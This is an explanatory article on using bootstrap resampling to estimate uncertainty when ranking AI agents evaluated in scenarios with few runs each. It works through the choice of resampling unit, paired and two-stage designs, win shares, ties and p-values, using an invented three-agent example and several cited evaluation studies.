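# Bootstrap resampling for ranking AI agents when each evaluation cell has few runs

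## Agents, cells and repeated conversations

Bootstrap resampling is a statistical method for estimating how much a study's result would change if someone repeated the study, using only the data already collected. A computer draws many new data sets from the observed one and recalculates the result on each. The spread of these results indicates how uncertain the original result is. Evaluators of AI agents can use the method to check whether a ranking of agents would change if they repeated the evaluation.

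An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take several steps towards a goal, for instance by using software tools or talking to a customer. Developers usually have several agent variants, which differ in the model, prompt, tools or settings, and want to know which one to release. They run each variant in a set of scenarios, which are test situations with a task, a simulated user and a starting state. One complete run of an agent in a scenario is a conversation, made of several turns, and all the conversations of one agent in one scenario form a cell. The evaluator scores the conversations, averages the scores for each agent and ranks the agents by their averages. Cells often hold three or five conversations, and sometimes only one, so the ranking depends partly on chance.

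### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally picking each at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely candidate, but in practice its output still varies between runs. This happens because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of operations, which can change with the hardware and with the other requests a server handles in the same batch. When two candidates are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

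Variation also comes from outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a 2025 paper on inconsistency between trials, lists ambiguous task descriptions, tool errors, timeouts and delays in the environment. If a second language model plays the user, its choices vary too.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that automated tests mark as solved or unsolved. Six agents each made ten passes over the whole set at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 runs in all. An agent's overall success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten passes. The variation persisted at temperature zero, where one agent scored between 19.8 and 25.2 percent.

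Small differences grow because everything a model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. In one case that Bjarnason and colleagues traced, an agent had to add a method to part of the Django web framework. Two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

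Averages over 500 tasks hide most of this variation because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel, but a single cell has no other tasks to offset its luck. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that, given five attempts at each task, one agent with an average success rate of 34.4 percent would solve 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once but only 15.5 percent all five times. So with five runs per cell, more than a third of the cells would typically contain both successes and failures. Graded scores can also vary widely between runs. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

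Swings of this size can reverse a comparison. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs of one pairing (0.0107 on their quality scale) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages (0.0095). When they compared two pairings that shared a model, using the average of three runs for each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of all possible draws, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

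### Why cells stay small

More runs would help, but each one costs money. A single task can take an agent dozens of steps, and every step calls the model at least once. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) reports a cost of $225 for one pass of one agent over SWE-bench Verified. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a related benchmark with longer runs, with the most expensive of three models. Human scoring adds to the cost. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians read and rate each of 90 simulated conversations, a total of 270 ratings for a fairly small data set. They capped conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the clinicians' rating time.

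To compare agents fairly, an evaluator runs every agent on every scenario. With *K* agents, *S* scenarios and *N* conversations in total, each cell receives *N*/(*KS*) conversations, so even a large total can leave few in each cell. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 101 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. Just five attempts per cell comes to almost 45,000 runs.

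SIM-VAIL shows the same arithmetic in a safety evaluation. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built it to find out how chatbots respond to users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. They defined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, and six intents, such as seeking validation for a false belief. Each combination gave one user profile, 30 in all. A language model played each user in conversation with each of nine chatbots, and another language model scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 on a list of risks. Because chatbot output is not deterministic, the team ran every pairing of profile and chatbot three times from a fresh start. Three is the exact number in every cell, not an average:

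30 profiles × 9 chatbots × 3 conversations = 810 conversations.

Those conversations contain 6,329 turns, with a median of eight and a maximum of ten per conversation. Each chatbot had only 90 conversations, and each chatbot-profile cell had only three, so the number of turns can make the data set look larger than it is.

Weilnhammer and colleagues report how well the three repeats agreed as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between cells rather than between repeats of the same cell. It was 0.75 for single conversations and 0.9 for averages of three. Both values are high, but they depend on how far apart the cells' scores are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 for concerning behaviour, and the next best chatbot, GPT-5, averaged 3.02. A few repeats are enough to separate chatbots that far apart, but three may not be enough for two chatbots with similar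 averages, and a ranking usually contains some such pairs.

The study by Bentley and colleagues also has three conversations per cell, with three chatbots and ten user profiles, but a different language model played the user in each of the three conversations. Variation within a cell therefore reflects both chance and differences between the simulated users, which matters if an analyst treats the three conversations as repeats.

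### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

An evaluation produces one average per agent. Repeating the evaluation with the same design would produce a slightly different average. The distribution of an agent's average over all such repeats is the sampling distribution. Its standard deviation is the standard error, the usual measure of how far a result tends to fall from its long-run value by chance. For the mean of *n* independent scores with standard deviation *s*, the standard error is *s*/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many conversations.

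A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data to capture the true value, which here is the average the agent would reach over an unlimited number of conversations. The 95 percent in "95 percent confidence interval" describes the method, not any single interval. Suppose a thousand teams ran the same evaluation independently and each calculated a 95 percent confidence interval. If the method works, about 950 of the intervals would contain the true value, but no team could tell from its own data whether its interval was one of them.

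Coverage is the rate at which a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated studies. With only a few observations, it often falls well below the stated 95 percent. Some evaluators avoid making any claim about coverage. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research tasks, reports standard deviations for three complete runs of one agent as a description of the spread, without confidence intervals.

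### The bootstrap

Anyone who can run an evaluation only once can't observe the sampling distribution directly. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a way to approximate it from a single sample. In a made-up example, five conversations score 6, 8, 4, 7 and 5 on a ten-point scale, with a mean of 6. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw one of the five scores at random, note it and put it back. Do this five times. The result is a resample, a data set of the original size in which some scores appear more than once and others not at all. One resample might be 8, 4, 4, 7, 6.
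2. Recompute the statistic on the resample. The mean of 8, 4, 4, 7 and 6 is 5.8.
3. Repeat both steps many times, say 10,000. Another resample, 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, has a mean of 7.0, and another, 6, 4, 5, 5, 4, a mean of 4.8.
4. Sort the resampled means and read off the 2.5th and the 97.5th percentiles. The range between them is the 95 percent percentile interval.

Putting each score back is essential. Without replacement every resample would consist of the same five scores, and every mean would be 6.

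Five scores allow only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely sequences of draws, few enough to list. The means of these 3,125 resamples run from 4 to 8. Their standard deviation, which is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error, is 0.63, and the percentile interval runs from 4.8 to 7.2. With larger samples the list becomes too long, so a computer draws resamples at random. Raising the number of resamples from 10,000 to a million makes the percentiles steadier but adds no information about the agent, because the data still consist of five conversations.

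The bootstrap is based on the assumption that the sample can stand in for the population. In Efron's notation, the scores come from an unknown distribution *F*. The analyst replaces *F* with the observed distribution *F̂*, which gives each of the *n* observed scores a probability of 1/*n*, and then works out how the statistic varies in samples from *F̂*. The answer would be exactly right if *F̂* equalled *F*, but with small samples the two can differ a good deal. Efron simulated ten samples of 13 values each and used the bootstrap to estimate the error of the median, on a scale where the correct answer was 0.95. The ten estimates averaged 1.09 but ranged from 0.56 to 1.51.

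A resample also contains only values from the original sample, so no resample of the five scores above includes a 2 or a 10, even if the agent would earn a 2 in one of every ten conversations. The procedure relies on independent draws, and the original observations should be independent too. Separate conversations can meet that condition, but turns within the same conversation do not, because each turn builds on the ones before it.

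For scores of 0 and 1, such as failure and success, the bootstrap needs no simulation. In Efron's simplest example, if the observed success rate is *p*, the bootstrap distribution of the rate has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, the textbook formula for a proportion.

### Three agents in four scenarios

The running example is an invented evaluation of three agents, A, B and C, which could be three versions of a customer service assistant. Each agent has five conversations in each of four scenarios, which makes 12 agent-scenario cells and 60 conversations. The evaluator marks each conversation as a success or a failure and separately notes whether it contained a risk event, meaning something defined in advance as harmful or forbidden, such as revealing another customer's address. A conversation can succeed at its task and still contain a risk event.

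| Agent | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Successes | Success rate | Risk events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0 of 20 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 4 of 20, one in each scenario |
| C | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 1 of 20 |

The developer has two questions: is A better than B, and is A safer?

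A's success rate is ten percentage points higher than B's, a difference of two conversations, one in scenario 2 and one in scenario 4. If A had failed once more and B had succeeded once more, they would have tied at 15 successes each. If we treat each agent's 20 conversations as one simple sample, the formula above gives standard errors of 0.09 for A and 0.10 for B, about as large as A's lead.

The agents rank differently on safety. C is the weakest at the task but had fewer risk events than B, and A had none. A's zero count creates a separate problem for the bootstrap, because every resample of its 20 conversations will also contain zero risk events.

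### What the result is supposed to apply to

The question "Is A better than B?" is incomplete unless it specifies the setting. The developer may be asking about these four scenarios, other scenarios of the same kind, or real customers.

If the claim covers only the four scenarios, repeating the study means running the same scenarios again, and only the conversations vary. This is the right target when the scenarios are themselves the requirement, as in a fixed acceptance test.

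The four scenarios are usually a sample of those the same team might have written, and the developer wants to know whether A would also lead on four others. The choice of scenarios is then a second source of chance, because scenario 2, for example, may happen to suit A. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for question-and-answer tests. It separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the larger population of similar questions). According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work, intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the selection of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy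 but not in generalized accuracy.

Confusing the two is an old mistake. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces it to the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973. In his example, experimenters test particular nouns and verbs and conclude that nouns and verbs differ in general. Their statistics cover only the words they tested, and other words might have given a different result. An evaluator who reruns four scenarios a thousand times and concludes that A is the better agent overall makes the same error.

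Resampling can address both of these targets if the analyst resamples the right units. It cannot show how agents would perform in real use, because every resample consists of conversations from the evaluation, and none contains a real customer, an unforeseen request or a later version of the product. SIM-VAIL's designers acknowledge this gap. Their simulated users came from a finite set of profiles and were instructed to provoke failures. The team also reached the chatbots through programming interfaces, without the system prompts, safety software and user memory that a consumer product may add. When Bentley and colleagues asked their clinicians how realistic the simulated users seemed, the ratings were mixed.

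In the flight delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first scored the agents' programs on flights from 2006. When they scored the same programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the starting code remained. Resampling the 2006 scores could not have revealed that loss.

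## Choosing what to resample

A bootstrap imitates a repeat of the study by drawing resampling units from the data with replacement. It treats these units as independent and assumes that a repeat of the study would replace them with new ones. In an agent evaluation, the unit could be a turn, a conversation or a scenario. In the running example, changing the unit moves agent A's win share over B (the fraction of resamples in which A scores higher) from 72 to 94 percent on the same data.

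### Why turns are the wrong unit

Some evaluators score every turn of a conversation, for example on whether the agent followed a safety rule, and average over all turns. Scores from the same conversation tend to be similar. An agent that misreads a customer's request in turn 2 will probably give poor answers in turns 3 to 10. Ten scores from one conversation therefore contain less information than ten scores from ten conversations.

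The size of the loss depends on two numbers: *m*, the number of turns per conversation, and *ρ*, the correlation between two scores from the same conversation. Suppose there are *n* conversations and each turn score has variance *σ*². The sum of the *m* scores in one conversation then has variance *mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*², where the second term comes from the pairs of turns that vary together. Averaging over all *nm* turns gives

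variance of the mean = (*σ*²/*nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The first factor is the variance for *nm* independent scores. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would give the same variance.

For 20 conversations of 10 turns each with *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 turns are equivalent to about 54 independent scores. Treating all 200 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.9, the square root of 3.7. The turns would be equivalent to 200 independent scores if *ρ* were 0, and to only 20, one per conversation, if *ρ* were 1.

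Resampling turns leads to the same error. As an extreme case, suppose every turn passes in ten of the 20 conversations and fails in the other ten, so the pass rate is 0.5. A bootstrap that draws 200 single turns gives a standard error of 0.035, while one that draws 20 whole conversations gives 0.11. The larger figure is correct because a repeat of the study would produce 20 new conversations, each passing or failing as a whole.

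Drawing whole conversations also means the analyst doesn't have to estimate *ρ*. The turns of a conversation stay together in every resample, which preserves any dependence among them, even if it's stronger between neighbouring turns or differs between conversations. This doesn't matter in the running example, because the evaluator gives each conversation a single mark for success.

### A test on 202 conversations

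In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) measured how much the choice of unit matters in real data. The data set contains 202 conversations between people and four chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude). Each conversation has between 11 and 507 turn pairs, each made up of a user turn and a reply, for a total of 11,639. Schessl calculated 66 measures for each turn pair, such as how much the meaning of the text had changed since the previous pair, and checked whether they were associated with three labels for manipulative behaviour by the chatbot.

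Schessl found 81 significant associations when he treated all turn pairs as independent and corrected for the number of tests. He then retested each one with a bootstrap of whole conversations, in which he drew 202 conversations with replacement, pooled their turns, recomputed the correlation and repeated this 2,000 times. A second test used a formula from climate science for the effective sample size, *n*(1 − *ρ*₁)/(1 + *ρ*₁), where *ρ*₁ is the correlation between each turn and the next. This formula suits a series in which dependence fades with distance, whereas the design effect uses one correlation for all pairs of turns in a conversation. He counted an association as robust only if it passed both tests, and 47 of the 81 did.

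The loss of information varied greatly between measures. For the change in meaning from one turn to the next, *ρ*₁ was 0.057, and the 11,639 turn pairs held as much information as 10,394 independent pairs. For running totals, which include every earlier turn, *ρ*₁ was 0.928 and the effective number was 435.

Schessl goes too far in concluding that the other 34 findings, or 42 percent, are artifacts of dependence between turns, because an association can be real and still fail a stricter test. In his own replication, he checked findings from 152 conversations against 50 he had set aside. Of the robust findings, 25 of 44 held up (57 percent), but so did 9 of the 30 that had passed only the pooled test (30 percent). The correction separated stronger findings from weaker ones, but it also discarded some that were probably true.

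A second limit is that five German-speaking users produced all 202 conversations. Conversations by the same person share habits, topics and phrasing, so they may depend on one another just as turns do. To support a claim about users in general, the bootstrap would have to resample users, and five are too few for that to be useful. The replication doesn't resolve this, because its 50 conversations come from the same small group.

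In agent evaluations, conversations are usually grouped by scenario rather than by user, as they are in Schessl. Conversations in the same scenario share a task and a starting state, so the design effect applies to them too. If an agent has 20 conversations split evenly across four scenarios and *ρ* between conversations in the same scenario is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 20 conversations give about as much information as nine independent ones. This loss matters only for claims about more than those four scenarios, so the evaluator has to choose the target of inference before the resampling unit.

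### Redrawing conversations in fixed scenarios

For a claim about only the four scenarios in the test, the computer draws conversations within each cell:

1. For each agent and each scenario, draw five conversations with replacement from the five in that cell.
2. Calculate each agent's success rate over its 20 drawn conversations.
3. Record the difference between A and B.
4. Repeat the first three steps, say, 10,000 times.

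Every resample then has five conversations per cell, as every repeat of the evaluation would. Drawing 20 conversations from an agent's whole pool would let that number vary, so one resample might contain nine conversations from scenario 3 and two from scenario 2. In this example, the extra variation raises the standard error of A's lead only slightly, from 0.130 to 0.136, but the increase is larger when scenarios differ more in difficulty.

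The computer draws separately from A's and B's conversations because they aren't naturally paired. A's third conversation in scenario 1 is no more related to B's third than to B's fifth. The exception is when something links particular conversations. In the chatbot study by Bentley and colleagues, for example, an analyst could match conversations in which the same language model played the user.

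A wins about 72 percent of the resamples, B wins 17 percent, and 11 percent are ties. The standard error of 0.13 is larger than A's lead of 0.10, so there is a real possibility that B would come out ahead in a repeat, even on these same four scenarios.

### Redrawing whole scenarios

For a claim about other scenarios of the same kind, the computer draws scenarios and keeps all their conversations:

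1. Draw four scenarios with replacement from the four in the test.
2. Include every conversation from each drawn scenario, twice if the scenario came up twice.
3. Calculate the agent's success rate over the included conversations.
4. Repeat many times.

This completes the procedure for one agent's average. Comparing agents also requires deciding whether each agent gets its own draw of scenarios or all agents share one.

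Drawing scenarios separately for each agent gives A a win share of 81 percent, with 12 percent ties and a standard error of 0.087. But it allows comparisons that could not occur in the original study. In one resample, A might have four copies of scenario 2, where it never failed, while B has four copies of scenario 3, where both agents struggled. The difference between their averages would then mostly reflect scenario difficulty.

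### Using the same scenarios for every agent

Pairing avoids this problem. The computer draws one set of four scenarios and uses it for every agent, so that in each resample all agents have taken the same test:

1. Draw four scenarios with replacement.
2. For every agent, include all its conversations from those same four scenarios.
3. Calculate all the agents' success rates and their differences.
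4. Repeat with a new shared draw.

The effect on the standard error follows from the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Resampling scenarios gives a variance of 0.0050 for A's average and 0.0025 for B's. If each agent gets a separate draw of scenarios, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum, 0.0075. If both agents share a draw, the covariance is 0.0025, because scenario 3 was hard for both. The variance of the difference then falls to 0.0025, which gives a paired standard error of 0.05. If A had done well where B did badly, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one.

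Pairing is valid when all the agents ran in the same scenarios, with the same task, simulated user and starting state. It then also matches a repeat of the evaluation more closely, since the repeat would run all the agents in whatever new scenarios it used. If each agent's scenarios were chosen independently, a repeat would choose them separately again, so the bootstrap should draw them separately too. Resampling within fixed cells doesn't require this choice, because every agent keeps all four scenarios in every resample.

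*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026), a benchmark for speech models, keeps all versions of the same conversation paired when resampling. It gave six models 354 source conversations in each of ten languages, once as written transcripts and once as audio. For each model, the researchers drew 354 source conversations with replacement and applied that draw to all ten languages and all input conditions. Treating each language version as a separate observation would have counted the 354 conversations as 3,540. Muse-Spark 1.2 had the largest loss, falling from a 64.0 percent success rate with transcripts to 32.4 percent with audio, and the interval for the drop runs from 28.0 to 35.1 percentage points.

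Each model had its own draw, so these intervals compare conditions within a model. Ranking the six models against one another would require using the same draw for all of them as well.

Missing runs can undermine pairing. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested whether long instructions written for a particular profession help a language model answer science questions. Kassis, who works for the company that publishes the instructions, found no consistent benefit. The study gave the model each question under five sets of instructions and kept only questions with a valid response under all five. After Kassis repeatedly tried to recover failed requests, this rule excluded only 43 of 4,531 questions.

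The repeated attempts were important because failures were unevenly spread. On the largest task, 335 of 1,200 requests failed on the first pass with the shortest instructions, but only 14 failed with the full profession-specific ones. Dropping all the affected questions then would have preserved the pairs but removed more than a quarter of the test. In an agent evaluation, dropping every scenario in which one agent crashed may likewise remove the scenarios that best distinguish the agents.

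### Why 94 percent deserves less trust than 72

With a shared draw, only the difference between A and B in each scenario affects the outcome. These differences are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The agents tie overall only if all four draws land on scenario 1 or 3, where they scored the same. This has probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. A wins in the other 15/16 of resamples, or 94 percent. B never wins, because it is not ahead in any scenario.

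A repeat with new scenarios would also have new conversations, so the uncertainty about other scenarios includes all the uncertainty about these four, plus whatever the choice of scenarios adds. The standard error should therefore be at least 0.13, but it has dropped to 0.05, which makes the evidence for A look much stronger than the 72 percent from fixed cells.

The cause is that the four observed scenario differences happen to agree far more closely than expected with only five conversations per agent in each scenario. They all lie within 0.1 of their mean, but if the success rates in the table were the true ones, chance alone would give each difference a standard error of about 0.26 on average. The bootstrap uses only these four numbers to estimate how much scenarios vary, so every resample reproduces their accidental agreement.

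A single conversation can change the paired result substantially. If B had succeeded in its one failed conversation in scenario 1, the differences would be −0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and A's paired win share would fall from 94 to 63 percent, with B winning 18 percent. Under resampling within fixed cells, A's win share would fall less, from 72 to about 58 percent.

The same reversal occurred in a much larger study. Kassis averaged the effect of the profession-specific instructions over nine tasks and found a loss of 0.6 percentage points. Redrawing questions within the nine fixed tasks gave an interval from −1.5 to +0.2. Redrawing the tasks, which should account for more uncertainty, gave a narrower interval, from −1.2 to just below zero, because the nine task effects happened to lie close together. An analyst who looked only at the second interval might have concluded that the instructions do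 harm.

Kassis also compared different resampling units within individual tasks. Where a task had at least eight groups of related questions, such as medical questions sorted by body system, he redrew whole groups. With fewer than eight, he considered this unstable and redrew single questions. Four tasks had fewer than eight groups, and their results show that redrawing groups can give either a narrower or a wider interval than redrawing questions. On questions about laboratory protocols, the interval was −2.0 to −1.0 points with groups and −3.7 to +1.0 with single questions. On a task about finding errors in protocols, it was −7.3 to +3.9 with groups and −4.8 to +2.3 with single questions.

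Kassis adopted the threshold of eight as a working rule after departing from his original plan, and he gives no derivation for it. A later section discusses whether even 12 or 15 units are enough for adequate coverage. Four scenarios are too few by any of these standards for a bootstrap that resamples only scenarios.

### Redrawing scenarios and then conversations

The two-stage bootstrap redraws both sources of chance:

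1. Draw four scenarios with replacement and use them for every agent.
2. For each agent and each drawn scenario, draw five conversations with replacement from that cell. If a scenario came up twice, draw its conversations afresh each time.
3. Calculate the success rates and the difference.
4. Repeat many times.

It has the same target as redrawing whole scenarios, but every resample now includes chance variation between conversations, even when the observed scenarios happen to agree.

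The variance of A's lead has two parts. The four scenario differences have a variance of 0.010. Chance within the cells contributes an average of 0.068 per scenario. In scenario 3, for example, each agent's rate has variance 0.6 × 0.4/5 = 0.048, so their difference has 0.096. Averaging over four draws gives

(0.010 + 0.068)/4 = 0.0195,

and its square root is a standard error of 0.14. A's win share is 71 percent.

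| What the computer redraws | Standard error of A's lead | A ahead | Tie | B ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations within the four fixed scenarios | 0.13 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Whole scenarios, separately for A and B | 0.09 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Whole scenarios, the same ones for A and B | 0.05 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| The same scenarios for A and B, then conversations | 0.14 | 71% | 11% | 18% |

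For a claim about other scenarios, the last row is the most defensible, but it still depends on only four scenarios. A standard error of 0.14 is about right if A's true lead is the same in every scenario, and probably too small if the lead varies. Four scenarios with five conversations per cell are too few to tell which is the case.

The two-stage method overstates the standard error when there are many scenarios. Each scenario's observed difference already includes random variation from its conversations, so redrawing whole scenarios captures that variation, and redrawing the conversations as well counts it twice. In the worst case, where the agents' true difference is the same in every scenario, the two-stage standard error is too large by a factor of up to about 1.4. It is therefore usually better to redraw only whole scenarios when there are dozens of them, but with a handful, the second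 stage protects against a misleadingly small standard error like the 0.05 above.

The same reasoning applies to evaluations with one run per cell. Each score that the bootstrap redraws includes the randomness in how the model generated its answer, so this randomness contributes to the width of the interval, even though the speech benchmark's researchers caution that their intervals leave it out. However, one run per cell isn't enough to tell how much of the spread comes from this randomness and how much from real differences between conversations.

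In a separate test of agents with software tools, Kassis had enough scenarios to resample whole scenarios. The agents attempted 60 bioinformatics problems, three times each with the profession-specific instructions and three times with a one-line prompt. Kassis averaged the three runs of each problem under each condition and resampled the 60 problems, which avoided treating the 180 runs per condition as independent observations. The instructions lowered the success rate by 10.0 points, with an interval from −16.7 to −3.3. With only the first run of each problem, the interval was −23.3 to 0.0. The two extra runs made the result more precise by reducing the random variation in each problem's average, even though the number of problems stayed the same.

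### When the groups overlap

A large number of conversations may come from only a few groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, studied how language models change their style depending on which model they are replying to. Their main data set has 940,000 short exchanges between models, but one group of comparisons used only five pairings of models. When they resampled the pairings first and then the exchanges within them, the 95 percent intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as when they resampled exchanges alone. This implies a design effect of about 1.5² = 2.25, so the exchanges held less than half the information they appeared to. The figure is uncertain because five pairings are below even Kassis's threshold of eight.

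The two-stage method is designed for nested groups, where each conversation belongs to one scenario and each scenario is separate from the others. In real evaluations, groups often overlap. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from language models. Participants asked a model each question 50 times, and Ding condensed each set of 50 answers into one row recording how often they agreed and whether the majority was right, which left 5,300 rows.

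Ding redrew participants and then questions within each participant. Participants wrote their own prompts, so rows from the same person could resemble each other. But each question also went to two or three participants on average, and a question that misleads a model for one participant will probably mislead it for another. The two-stage draw treats these repeats as unrelated questions, so Ding ran a second bootstrap that redrew questions instead of participants. The main result was that the correlation between agreement and correctness was lower for a larger model than for a smaller one. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference was −0.18 (interval −0.31 to −0.03) when he redrew participants and −0.15 (interval −0.27 to −0.03) when he redrew questions. The finding holds under either grouping, though neither bootstrap accounts for both kinds of overlap at once.

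Scenarios can overlap in the same way. In SIM-VAIL, the mental health evaluation, the 30 user profiles cover five vulnerabilities, with six profiles for each. Resampling the 30 profiles as independent units would be reasonable for a claim about other profiles built from the same parts, but a claim about other vulnerabilities would require resampling the five vulnerabilities instead, which is a very small sample.

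## Computing how often one agent beats another

After choosing a resampling unit, an analyst can compare two agents by recording the difference between their averages in each resample. These differences give both the win share and a percentile interval for the size of the lead.

### From resamples to a win share

The pseudocode below compares A and B on the four fixed scenarios of the running example. Using a different resampling unit changes only the lines that draw the samples.

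```
wins, ties, losses = 0, 0, 0
differences = empty list

repeat 10,000 times:
    a, b = 0, 0
    for each of the four scenarios:
        draw 5 of A's conversations with replacement; add the successes to a
        draw 5 of B's conversations with replacement; add the successes to b
    append (a - b) / 20 to differences
    if a > b: add 1 to wins
    if a = b: add 1 to ties
    if a < b: add 1 to losses

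interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of differences
win share of A = wins / 10,000
```

In one resample, A might get 5, 5, 2 and 4 successes in the four scenarios and B might get 3, 4, 4 and 2. A wins that resample by 16 successes to 13, a difference of 15 percentage points. In another, A might get 14 successes and B 15, which counts as a loss for A.

A's observed lead is 10 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −15 to +35 points. A's win share is again about 72 percent, with 11 percent ties and 17 percent losses. These figures come from approximating the resampled differences with a normal distribution that has a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 13. A simulation would give nearly the same numbers, because each difference adds up 40 separate draws and its distribution is almost symmetrical.

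The interval and the win share are both worth reporting because they answer different questions. *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for public transport kiosks, compared a small model given extra training with the much larger GPT-5.4 on 955 cases. The difference was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.93 to +0.94. A and B also tie in scenario 3, where each succeeded in three of five conversations, but the interval runs from −60 to +60 points. The win share favors neither agent in either comparison. Only the interval shows that the kiosk models performed almost equally, while five conversations per agent are too few to rule out a large difference between A and B.

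### Counting ties

Success rates over 20 conversations move in steps of five percentage points, so exact ties are common, and they are even more common with fewer conversations. In scenario 3 alone, about 25 percent of resamples end in a tie and each agent wins about 37 percent. Reporting only A's win share of 37 percent would make A look like the weaker agent.

The treatment of ties can change the reported share considerably. In the full comparison, A's share is 72 percent if ties count as non-wins, 77 percent if each tie counts as half a win, 81 percent if the analyst drops ties and 83 percent if ties count as wins. The safest choice is to report wins, ties and losses separately. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of creative responses, keeps a separate tie rate and calculates a win rate with ties as half-wins. Counting ties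 as half-wins also works for resamples when a single number is necessary, because two agents with identical results then get 50 percent each.

Software can miss ties when it compares averages stored as decimals, because rounding can make two equal averages differ in the last stored digit. The pseudocode avoids this by comparing whole numbers of successes. With graded scores, the analyst can treat differences below a tiny threshold as ties.

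### The connection to p-values

A one-sided p-value is the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two agents were equally good. A bootstrap test in *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates it by shifting the observed differences to centre on zero and then resampling them.

For A and B, this means subtracting 10 points from every resampled difference. A then leads by 10 points or more in 28 percent of the list, so the p-value is 0.28. Because the distribution is nearly symmetrical, 28 percent of the unshifted differences are also at or below zero (11 percent ties and 17 percent losses). A's win share is therefore 0.72, or one minus the p-value. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) takes its one-sided p-values directly from the unshifted differences.

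Many studies report two-sided p-values, which also count equally large leads for the other agent. For A and B the two-sided value is about 0.57. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, gave customer service agents either a plan written in advance for the task or an equally long string of shuffled words. With the model doubao-pro, the plans raised the success rate by 4.35 points, with a two-sided p-value of 0.60. This p-value is twice the smaller tail of the resampled differences, so the plans won in about 70 percent of the resamples and showed no benefit in the other 30 percent. A win share of 70 percent sounds like moderate support for the plans, but few readers would see any support in a p-value of 0.60.

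For the same reason, a 95 percent interval normally excludes zero only when the win share exceeds about 97.5 percent. On the 238 held-out cases of *MetroLLM-Bench*, a small model with extra training beat its original version by 1.97 points, with an interval from −0.17 to +4.16. Its win share would be about 96 percent by a normal approximation, even though the interval includes zero.

Win shares no longer match p-values when there are very few units to resample. Redrawing the four scenarios as wholes, with the same draw for both agents, gave A a win share of 94 percent, which would imply a p-value of 0.06. A sign-flip test, which *evalci* also includes, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.25. If the agents were interchangeable, each scenario difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. A's differences of 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2 allow 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs, and the average lead reaches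 the observed 10 points in the four patterns where both nonzero differences are positive.

### Equal agents usually produce a leader

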